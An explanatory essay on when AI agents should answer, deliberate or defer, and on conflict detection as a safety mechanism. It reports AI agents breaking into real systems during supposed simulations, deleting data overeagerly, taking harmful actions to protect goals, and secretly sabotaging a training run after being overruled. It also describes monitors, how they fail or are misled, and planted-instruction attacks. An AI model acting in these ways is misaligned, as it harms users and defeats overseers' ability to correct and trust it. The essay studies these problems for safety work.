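*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out when a classifier should reject an input instead of guessing. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the classifier should answer only when its best answer has a probability of at least 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The classifier answers if either has a probability above 0.8, and otherwise rejects the input. With two answers, rejection is useful only if c is below 0.5, because a random guess has an average penalty of 0.5.

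The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) warns against relying on the rule when a model has estimated the probabilities from data, as language models do. An overconfident model would reject too few inputs.

Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish two reasons to reject an input. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model can't separate the possible answers, for example because cases with different answers look alike. Novelty rejection applies when the input is too different from the training examples. This distinction roughly matches the one between conflict and ignorance. But Chow's rule considers only the probability of the best answer, so it would have accepted the answer of the network that confidently classified a rotated 1 as a 2.

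### Answering, deliberating or deferring

Chow's rule leaves out the option of thinking for longer. Suppose an error costs 100, deferring costs 5, and deliberating costs 1 and halves the probability of error, p. If the person who takes over is always right, the expected costs are

- answering now: 100p
- deliberating and then answering: 1 + 50p
- deferring: 5

Answering gives the lowest loss when p is below 2 percent, deliberating when p is between 2 and 8 percent, and deferring when p is above 8 percent. The table also shows the loss when deliberation does not reduce errors, as when a model lacks the fact it needs.

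| Probability of error | Answer now | Deliberate, halving errors | Deliberate, with no effect | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 4% | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6% | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 11 | 5 |

When deliberation has no effect, its expected loss is always 1 more than that of answering immediately, so it is never the best choice. The model should then answer if p is below 5 percent and defer if it is higher, which is Chow's rule with c = 5/100. At an error probability of 6 percent, a model should therefore think longer about a conflict it can resolve but defer if it lacks the relevant knowledge, and a confidence score alone can't distinguish these two cases.

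Deliberation may also settle some questions completely and leave others unchanged. Suppose p is 20 percent and deliberation settles half of these questions. If the model deliberates and then defers only the unsettled half, the average cost is 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, compared with 5 for deferring immediately. But the model has to recognise which questions it has settled, which is difficult if deliberation leaves it confident in a guess, as happened with gpt-oss-20b on factual questions.

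### How good the other decision-maker is

The person who takes over can also be wrong. If they make an error 2 percent of the time, the expected loss from deferring in the example rises from 5 to 7, and deliberation remains the best choice until the model's error probability exceeds 12 percent.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train a system that takes the expert's errors into account. A classifier h proposes an answer, and a rejector r decides who answers, with r = 1 for the expert and r = 0 for the classifier. If y is the correct answer and m is the expert's answer, the system's error rate is

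L = E[1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1)]

The function 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. To minimise L, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier:

max_y P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

A model that is 60 percent sure about an X-ray should therefore answer if the expert is right about such X-rays only 55 percent of the time. If the model is 95 percent sure but the expert is right 98 percent of the time, it should defer, provided that consulting the expert costs nothing.

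Mozannar and Sontag add an output to the classifier that stands for deferring to the expert. Training always raises the score of the correct answer, and it also raises the score for deferring on examples that the expert got right. The classifier can then specialise in cases the expert finds hard. In one illustration, the expert is always right about the larger of two groups, and the classifier is too simple to handle both. A classifier trained alone fits neither group, while one trained together with the rejector, which decides when to defer, can concentrate on the smaller group.

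This method requires a record of the expert's decisions on many similar cases. A hospital might have one for its radiologists, but a chatbot usually has no record of how well a particular user answers a particular kind of question.

### Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer

Sometimes the uncertainty is about what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this with a simple game between a human and a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it does not know exactly. It can

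- act without asking
- propose the action and wait, which lets the human either allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which has a value of 0

Suppose U is 10 with a probability of 80 percent and −20 with a probability of 20 percent. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If the human knows U and chooses rationally, they will stop the action only when it is harmful, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

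Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision is valuable to the robot as information, much as the coach timetable is to the traveller who is choosing between a coach and a train.

The incentive to wait depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot were certain that U was 10, waiting would gain nothing, and any chance of the human stopping it by mistake would make acting better than waiting. A robot that is certain but wrong therefore also has no reason to wait.

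Whether deferring helps also depends on the human's judgement. In the example, if the human makes the wrong choice more than a third of the time, the robot does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. More uncertainty is not always better, because a robot that knows too little about what people want can't pick a useful action to propose.

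Later work found other ways the incentive to defer can fail. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that it can disappear if programmers make mistakes in the agent's model of what people might value. According to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, it can also fail if human feedback has a drawback or the game repeats. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) examines whether it survives when several agents interact, since an agent that expects a rival to act first does worse by waiting.

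Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code is old or new, and only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

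| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission without saying which code it has, the human's best policy is to agree only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, the human could choose correctly every time, and the average would be 2. A model in conflict should therefore describe the evidence on both sides when it asks for help, because "Shall I continue?" gives the person little information to base a decision on.

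These results describe ideal agents that calculate expected values. They show when deferring would be rational, but language models may ask questions simply because their training rewarded doing so.

### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code, a tool in which Claude models write and edit software. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

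In 35 percent of Claude's stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, which could reflect a conflict between two good options. In 13 percent, it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 12 percent it needed passwords or other access, which is closer to ignorance than to conflict. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories. Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features may have prompted some of them. The study doesn't report how often Claude asked needlessly or failed to ask when it should have.

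Benchmarks can measure both kinds of mistake by pairing each problematic task with an ordinary version. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks for agents, which are models that use tools. In one pair, an agent has to check that a document is the approved 2024 version before summarising it. In the problematic version, the file's own data gives the year as 2024, but a registry gives it as 2025. The agent has to refuse or ask for clarification, and stopping without explanation counts as a failure.

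| Model | Failed to abstain when it should have | Failed the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 40.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.0% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.6% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 8.3% |

The last column is an upper limit on needless abstention because it also includes agents that tried the ordinary task and failed. Newer models may do better on both measures.

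Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories. On average, models handled both versions correctly in 28 percent of these pairs, compared with 67 percent when the agent lacked a necessary tool. In the three categories where the problem appeared only during the work, including conflicting evidence, 74 percent of the failures to abstain came after a tool had returned the relevant information. The conflict was therefore often in the agent's context, but the experiment does not show whether it was active in the model's internal state.

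Some agents recognised the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The agents also refused or asked about as often in problematic tasks where their actions would change something (63 percent) as in those that only required a report (62 percent). Under Chow's rule, they should be more cautious where a mistake would do more harm.

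*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for clarification when a data analysis task has two reasonable readings. For example, the instructions say to predict "value", which could refer to either of two columns in the data. Without an invitation to ask, five agents built their analysis on the wrong column in 39 to 63 percent of the tasks. They flagged the ambiguity in their final answers at most 4 percent of the time, even when they had noted it in their reasoning traces. When they could ask one question, the rate of wrong choices fell from 59 to 4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 63 to 24 percent for GPT-5.4.

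How often the agents asked questions depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94 percent of the tasks with an unclear column and in none of the clear ones. But when the missing information was how the analysis would be scored, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5 percent of the unclear tasks with this prompt, and GPT-5.4 never asked. A prompt that encouraged questions led to many needless ones. On clear versions of the column tasks, 88 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style.

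An agent that asks for clarification more often isn't necessarily better. *AM-Bench* (2026) measures the possible gain from clarification by comparing an agent's score on an unclear task with its score when it has all the information. The gain across all runs depends on how often the agent asks and how much the missing information would help in those cases. An agent that asks in 80 percent of its runs could gain 0.04 if the answers would add an average of 0.05 to its score in those runs, while an agent that asks in 20 percent could gain 0.08 if they would add 0.40.

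Models that are better at solving problems are not reliably better at abstaining. In *AgentAbstain*, models that completed the ordinary version of a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain on the problematic version. AbstentionBench mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from 20 datasets (*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 2026). Its results showed that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining, according to *PhantomBench* (2026). Training aimed directly at abstention can help. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter model trained this way handled unanswerable questions as well as much larger models, or better.

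### Predicting abstention before any text

Before a model writes anything, its activations may show that it is going to abstain. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, asked a model to reason about each question and then either answer or decline. They trained linear probes to predict which it would do from the activations on the prompt alone. The probes made a prediction only when their confidence exceeded a threshold set on separate examples.

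The probes made confident predictions for just over 15 percent of the questions in one dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions and 44 percent in another. In a third dataset, where the model had to refuse harmful requests, they did so for 83 percent. These predictions were right more than 90 percent of the time. Software could use such a probe to pass a question to a person without waiting for the model to write a trace that ends in a refusal.

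However, the probes only predict whether a model will abstain, and that choice can be wrong. Ashok and May found that similar probes could not predict which multiple-choice questions the model would get wrong, so such probes would miss many of the cases where deferring is most useful. The probes may also have detected the topic of a harmful request or the wording of an unanswerable question, rather than a conflict between answers. They did worse when the model went on to write longer responses, and they could not have detected a conflict that arose only during the reasoning.

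## The case for conflict detection as a safety mechanism

Suppose a hospital tells a software agent to free up storage before midnight, and the agent finds a folder of old patient scans with no backup. Its instructions are a reason to delete the folder, but its training on medical records is a reason to keep it. If both actions are active in the model's internal state, a detector could pick up the conflict and make the agent reconsider the deletion, or ask someone, before it deletes anything.

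### The argument in five premises

The case for building such a detector rests on five premises:

1. Effective conflict often precedes a harmful choice.
2. A detector can read the conflict with a tolerable number of false alarms.
3. The signal reliably triggers deliberation or deferral.
4. Deliberation or deferral moves the choice towards the safe option.
5. The arrangement survives further training and hostile inputs.

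The case for conflict detection is strongest if the goal is to prevent only some harmful choices. A model in conflict over a harmful action already represents a reason against it, so further thought only has to weigh that reason properly. Developers would not have to foresee every dangerous situation, because the system could use competing answers to identify the decisions that need more thought. Since most actions involve no conflict, it could use extra computation only on the few that do.

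The first four premises multiply:

share of harm prevented = share preceded by conflict × share of conflicts detected × share of detections that trigger a response × share of responses that correct the choice

If these shares are 80, 90, 100 and 50 percent, the mechanism prevents 36 percent of harmful actions. If only half the detections trigger a response, it prevents 18 percent.

### Does conflict come before harm?

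AI companies write specifications for how their models should behave, and the principles in them can clash. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The researchers collected answers from 12 models, scored how far each answer favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. Over 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

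They also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. On a random sample of the requests, all five gave answers that violated or arguably violated the specification 1.1 percent of the time. On requests where these five disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1 percent. Clashing principles therefore seem to be a common source of bad answers. But disagreement between models does not show conflict within any of them. If six models confidently favour one value and six the other, the disagreement is large even though no model has two answers competing inside it.

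Some harmful answers follow signs of conflict within a single model. In an example from *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), a model writes in its reasoning that a request is illegal and that it should not answer, then answers anyway. *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (2026) reports that models are less likely to refuse when a prompt puts their objectives in conflict.

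Other harmful choices look settled. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 dilemmas. In each, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could either do the harm to preserve the goal or refuse and lose the goal. The model answered with one token, and the researchers compared the logits of the two answers:

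d = z(harm) − z(refuse)

probability of choosing harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This probability was close to 0 in 62 dilemmas and close to 1 in 135, so the model was undecided in at most 55 of the 252. A monitor that flagged cases where two answers had nearly equal output probabilities would have missed most of the harmful choices.

Yet both considerations had influenced these choices. The researchers also had the model compare the goals with one another, and the harms with one another, and used the results to give each goal an importance and each harm a severity. A simple sum then explained 56 percent of the variation in d across dilemmas they had held back:

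d ≈ α + β_G × importance − β_H × severity

A one-sided answer can therefore result from weighing two opposed considerations, both of which may have been active in earlier layers. Jaipersaud and Creager did not examine those layers, so a probe there might have found conflicts that did not appear in the output.

A detector can't find a conflict if the model never considers the reason against an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes accidents in which a coding agent went further than its user wanted, for example by deleting shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction. Anthropic says such overeager actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

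Anthropic also investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack it. When the investigators reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The clues gave the model a reason not to attack that it had not been considering.

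A model with a settled harmful aim may also show no conflict, because it knows the rule it is breaking but gives it no weight. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead. Conflict detection is best suited to a model that recognises the harm and is still undecided. Nobody has measured what share of harmful actions come from models in this state, so the 80 percent in the calculation above is an assumption.

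### Can a detector avoid too many false alarms?

Probes can predict some bad answers before the model gives them. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) studied requests that set two values against each other. For example, helping someone remove a wasp nest without a professional is useful but risky. They told the model which value should take priority and trained probes to predict whether its answer would violate that priority. Using only the activations at the end of the prompt, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88 in three sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that read the text.

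However, these probes do not measure conflict. Each value i has a score P_i, computed from the activations, and the prediction depends on the difference between two scores:

m_ij = P_i − P_j

This difference is small both when two values have equally strong support and when neither has any. Like entropy, it therefore cannot distinguish conflict from ignorance. The researchers also had to specify which two values were in tension, so the probes could not detect unexpected conflicts.

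Chan and colleagues used probes to predict, from a model's activations while it wrote its reasoning trace, whether it would comply with a harmful request. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of safe answers a monitor finds with the share of its safe predictions that are correct. The probes scored 69 to 74 on three sets of requests, while the best monitor that read the text of the trace scored 52 to 65. Every request was harmful, so the test did not measure how often the probes would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

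In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues applied a probe at every token of the trace. How much the probe's score fluctuated, and whether it was rising or falling, helped predict what the model would do. A fluctuating score could mean that the model is moving between two answers, but it could have other causes. The method of combining tokens also mattered. Max-pooling, which keeps only the highest values, gave an AUROC of up to 0.95, while averaging over tokens or using only the last one performed close to chance.

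Looking for a single high score makes false alarms more likely as traces get longer. If each token had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a trace of 1,000 tokens would have a 63 percent chance of at least one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real conflicts, and the probe by Tang and colleagues already missed nearly half of the tokens in conflicting passages.

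Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, 80 percent of harmful actions show conflict, and the detector catches 90 percent of those conflicts. It also flags 5 percent of harmless actions. Out of 1,000 actions, it flags

- 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 harmful actions
- 999 × 0.05 = 50 harmless ones

About 51 actions are therefore flagged, and only one flag in 70 is correct. Whether this many false alarms is tolerable depends on how the system responds to a flag. If an ordinary action uses one unit of computation and deliberation uses ten more, deliberating on every flag adds about 510 units to the original 1,000, an increase of about half. If deliberation corrects half of the harmful actions that the detector flags, the average number of harmful actions falls from 1 to 0.64.

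The table compares this with other policies. The figure of 13.6 percent in the last row comes from an experiment by Anthropic.

| Policy | Extra computation | Requests to a person | Harmful actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deliberate on every flag | 510 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Deliberate on every action | 10,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ask a person who is always right about every flag | 0 | 51 | 0.28 |
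| Ask a person who catches 13.6% of harmful actions about every flag | 0 | 51 | 0.90 |

The best argument for having a detector is that deliberating only on the cases it flags achieves 72 percent of the benefit of deliberating on every case, with about 5 percent of the extra computation.

People become less attentive when they have to answer dozens of routine questions, so they prevent less harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent blocked it. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers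 might have been more careful on their own projects. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude asked them to approve, so a few substantial questions may get more attention than many small ones.

The 5 percent false-alarm rate in the example may be too low, because many harmless actions involve real conflict. An agent choosing between two equally good names for a file is in conflict, and a good detector should flag it. If a tenth of harmless actions involve conflict, and the detector flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, it would flag about 136 actions in 1,000. Deliberating on all of them would more than double the total computation. To avoid this, the system would also have to account for the stakes, for example by running the detector only when an action is hard to undo.

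Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, works similarly but looks for dangerous actions rather than conflict. A Claude model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, then quickly decides whether to flag the action. If it does, it reads the same text again and reasons step by step. In Anthropic's tests, the quick filter flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, which Anthropic treated as harmless, and the reasoning step reduced this to 0.4 percent. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the whole system would block about five of every 1,000 actions, and roughly one in six blocks would be correct. Checking each flag a second time can therefore make it practical to involve a person.

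Even this may not be enough when serious harm is much rarer than 1 in 1,000. To find more incidents like the four break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

### Who acts on the signal?

A conflict signal can trigger deliberation in two ways. Software outside the model can read a probe and interrupt the model when the probe's score is high, or the model itself can respond to the signal.

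| | Outside software reads a probe | The model acts on its own signal |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what happens next | The developers, through a fixed rule | The model |
| Conflicts it can respond to | Those similar to the probe's training examples | Any that the model has learned to use |
| If the model favours the harmful option | The rule still applies, provided the probe detects something | The model may ignore the signal |
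| What it requires | Access to the activations | Training that links the signal to a suitable response |

Outside software can easily satisfy the third premise, because a program can pause an agent whenever a score passes a threshold. Auto mode also has a fixed rule for deferral, which requires a person to take over approvals after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

There is less reason to rely on the model. Gemma's internal signal about its own errors affects its later judgements, and Llama sometimes restarts an answer that has gone off topic, but neither experiment measured conflict between answers. Agents also often fail to ask for help after a tool returns contradictory evidence. In one of the four break-ins, an internal research model at Anthropic concluded that it was attacking a real system and stopped. When the investigators reran the model from points in the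 same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

A model that acts on its own signal may be able to respond to conflicts that no researcher has trained a probe to find. But it can also interpret the evidence in a biased way. During another break-in, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to recognise them as real. The reasoning also misled a monitor that read it. Anthropic's auto mode avoids this problem by hiding the agent's explanations from the model that checks its actions.

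A probe can detect conflict without relying on the model's explanations, but only while the conflict is active. If biased reasoning has already weakened the reason against an action, the probe may find nothing by the time the agent acts. Software would therefore have to read the signal throughout the task, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues did with their own signal.

### Does deliberation lead to the safer choice?

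OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early method for making models reason about safety before they answer:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in its prompt, collect answers whose reasoning refers to the rules, and then delete the rules from the prompts.
3. Train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules by itself.
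4. Train it further with rewards from a second model that can see the rules.

OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The method also does not depend on detecting conflict, because the model learns to consult the rules whether or not two answers compete.

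Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested more directly whether longer thinking makes a model safer. They varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while an attacker tried to make them break a rule. When the rule was clear, such as a rule to ignore instructions planted in a web page, more reasoning often brought the attacker's success rate close to zero. In a separate test, people needed an average of 11 attempts to make o1-preview break a content rule at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

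Longer reasoning helped much less when it was unclear whether the rules forbade an answer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its safety rules to the law. More time can help the judge apply a clear law, but it does not settle what an ambiguous law should mean.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in 12 open-weight models. When the researchers raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35 percent of planted instructions to ignoring about 75 percent. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of harmful requests at every limit. The researchers suggest that such requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to help.

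This is a serious problem for the argument, because conflicts between values are often ambiguous in the same way. A conflict detector would make a model deliberate over many of its hardest judgements, but in these experiments longer reasoning helped least with unclear cases. The hospital's agent could reason its way to the right decision if it knew a rule against deleting medical records without a backup. If its only rules were to be helpful and careful, more reasoning might not settle what to do.

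Deliberation also can't help unless the model has learned what to look for. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested whether models give harmful answers about armed conflicts, such as calling it an open question whether a genocide happened when international courts have confirmed that it did. Each model had 90 conversations, with and without a mode that lets it reason before answering.

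| Model | Failures without reasoning | Failures with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6% | 9% |

When users pushed for "balance", DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 87 percent of the time without reasoning and 80 percent of the time with it. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning failed in only 7 percent of these conversations. Kryshtal concludes that reasoning helps models that have already learned the right principles. But the samples are small. Claude failed about 15 times without reasoning and 7 times with it, and the three extra failures by GPT-5.4-mini could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded the conversations, including its own.

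*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in models that read images. Extra computation helped them resist manipulated images mainly if training had already made them fairly resistant.

A conflict detector could trigger either a weighing of competing principles or rationalisation, so whether a model reasons honestly matters as much as how long it reasons. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in reasoning traces, distinguishes the two. A model that weighs principles might still refuse, whereas one that rationalises has already decided to comply and looks for a charitable reading of the user's intent to justify it.

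Deliberation also has to begin before the model commits to an answer. Jaipersaud and Creager inserted either the harmful answer or the refusal into the transcript, as if the model had already given it, and then asked the model to act. It took the harmful action about 98 percent of the time after the harmful answer and about 3 percent after the refusal. Chan and colleagues' probes could predict from the first 20 sentences of a reasoning trace whether an answer up to 50 sentences later would be safe. Software could therefore intervene early, but the result also suggests these models' later reasoning often didn't change the outcome.

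Deliberating on false alarms can do harm too. In the base-rate example, deliberation prevents 0.36 harmful actions but also reconsiders 50 harmless ones. If it made more than 0.7 percent of those 50 harmful, it would do more harm than good. He and Feng's slow model did change some correct answers to wrong ones. Deliberation can also dismiss a correct alarm. On 52 real overeager actions, the quick filter in Anthropic's auto mode missed 6.6 percent, and the full system missed 17 percent, so the reasoning step let through about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reasoning identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

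### Further training and hostile inputs

A conflict signal can stop working if developers use it as a training target. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two numbers in a model's activations. A conflict produces the activations (2, 0), which the probe scores as 2. If training penalises high scores, the model could learn to resolve its conflicts sooner, as the developers intended. But it could also learn to represent the same conflict as (0, 2), which the probe scores as 0. Training would reward both changes equally, so developers could not tell from the score alone which one the model had learned.

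This can happen even if no one trains on the score directly. If users dislike delays and questions, training on their ratings will penalise whatever leads the model to pause, including its response to conflict. Ordinary updates to the weights can also move the signal away from the direction the probe reads. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the probe's score out of the reward and, after each round of training, testing the probe on new examples with known conflicts.

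Hostile inputs can exploit the link between conflict and computation. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker can make a model think less than it should, and they suggest that other inputs might trap it in long, useless reasoning. If an attacker pushed the share of flagged actions in the base-rate example from 5 to 50 percent, total computation would rise to about six times the original. A limit on deliberation would contain this increase, but the system would need a rule for flagged actions beyond the limit. If it blocked them, the attacker could halt the service, and if it allowed them, the attacker could use up the limit before attempting something harmful. Sudden changes in how much a model thinks are at least easy to monitor.

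Wu and colleagues found that longer traces were more likely to contain material an attacker wanted, such as a secret from the prompt, even when the final answer did not. This weakness matters most if outsiders can read the trace or if the model can use tools while it reasons.

A mechanism that resists interference may also resist correction. Llama sometimes returns to its original topic while researchers steer it towards another. This would be useful against an attacker, but developers may want to steer a model to correct it. Che and Wu changed how Qwen2.5-7B balanced pairs of values by adjusting its activations. A model that treated such a change as a conflict and restored its earlier balance would undo the correction.

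One of Lynch and colleagues' simulations shows how a model might resist correction by other means. Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at an AI company that was training a model to remove some of its internal representations. The agent had objected, and its managers had overruled it. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly interfered with the work. In one of these, it replaced the data for the change with zeros so that the training would have no effect. Its reasoning trace from that run showed that it recognised the disagreement, thought about what to do, and worked out how to avoid detection. The researchers had designed the scenario to provoke secret interference, but ten of the other 11 models never did this in 200 runs.

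More deliberation would not have made that agent safer. When a conflict is about whether people may correct the model, the model should defer to them, because its own judgement may need correcting. As in the off-switch game, a model that is certain it is right has no incentive to defer, so the rule to defer would have to apply however confident the model is.
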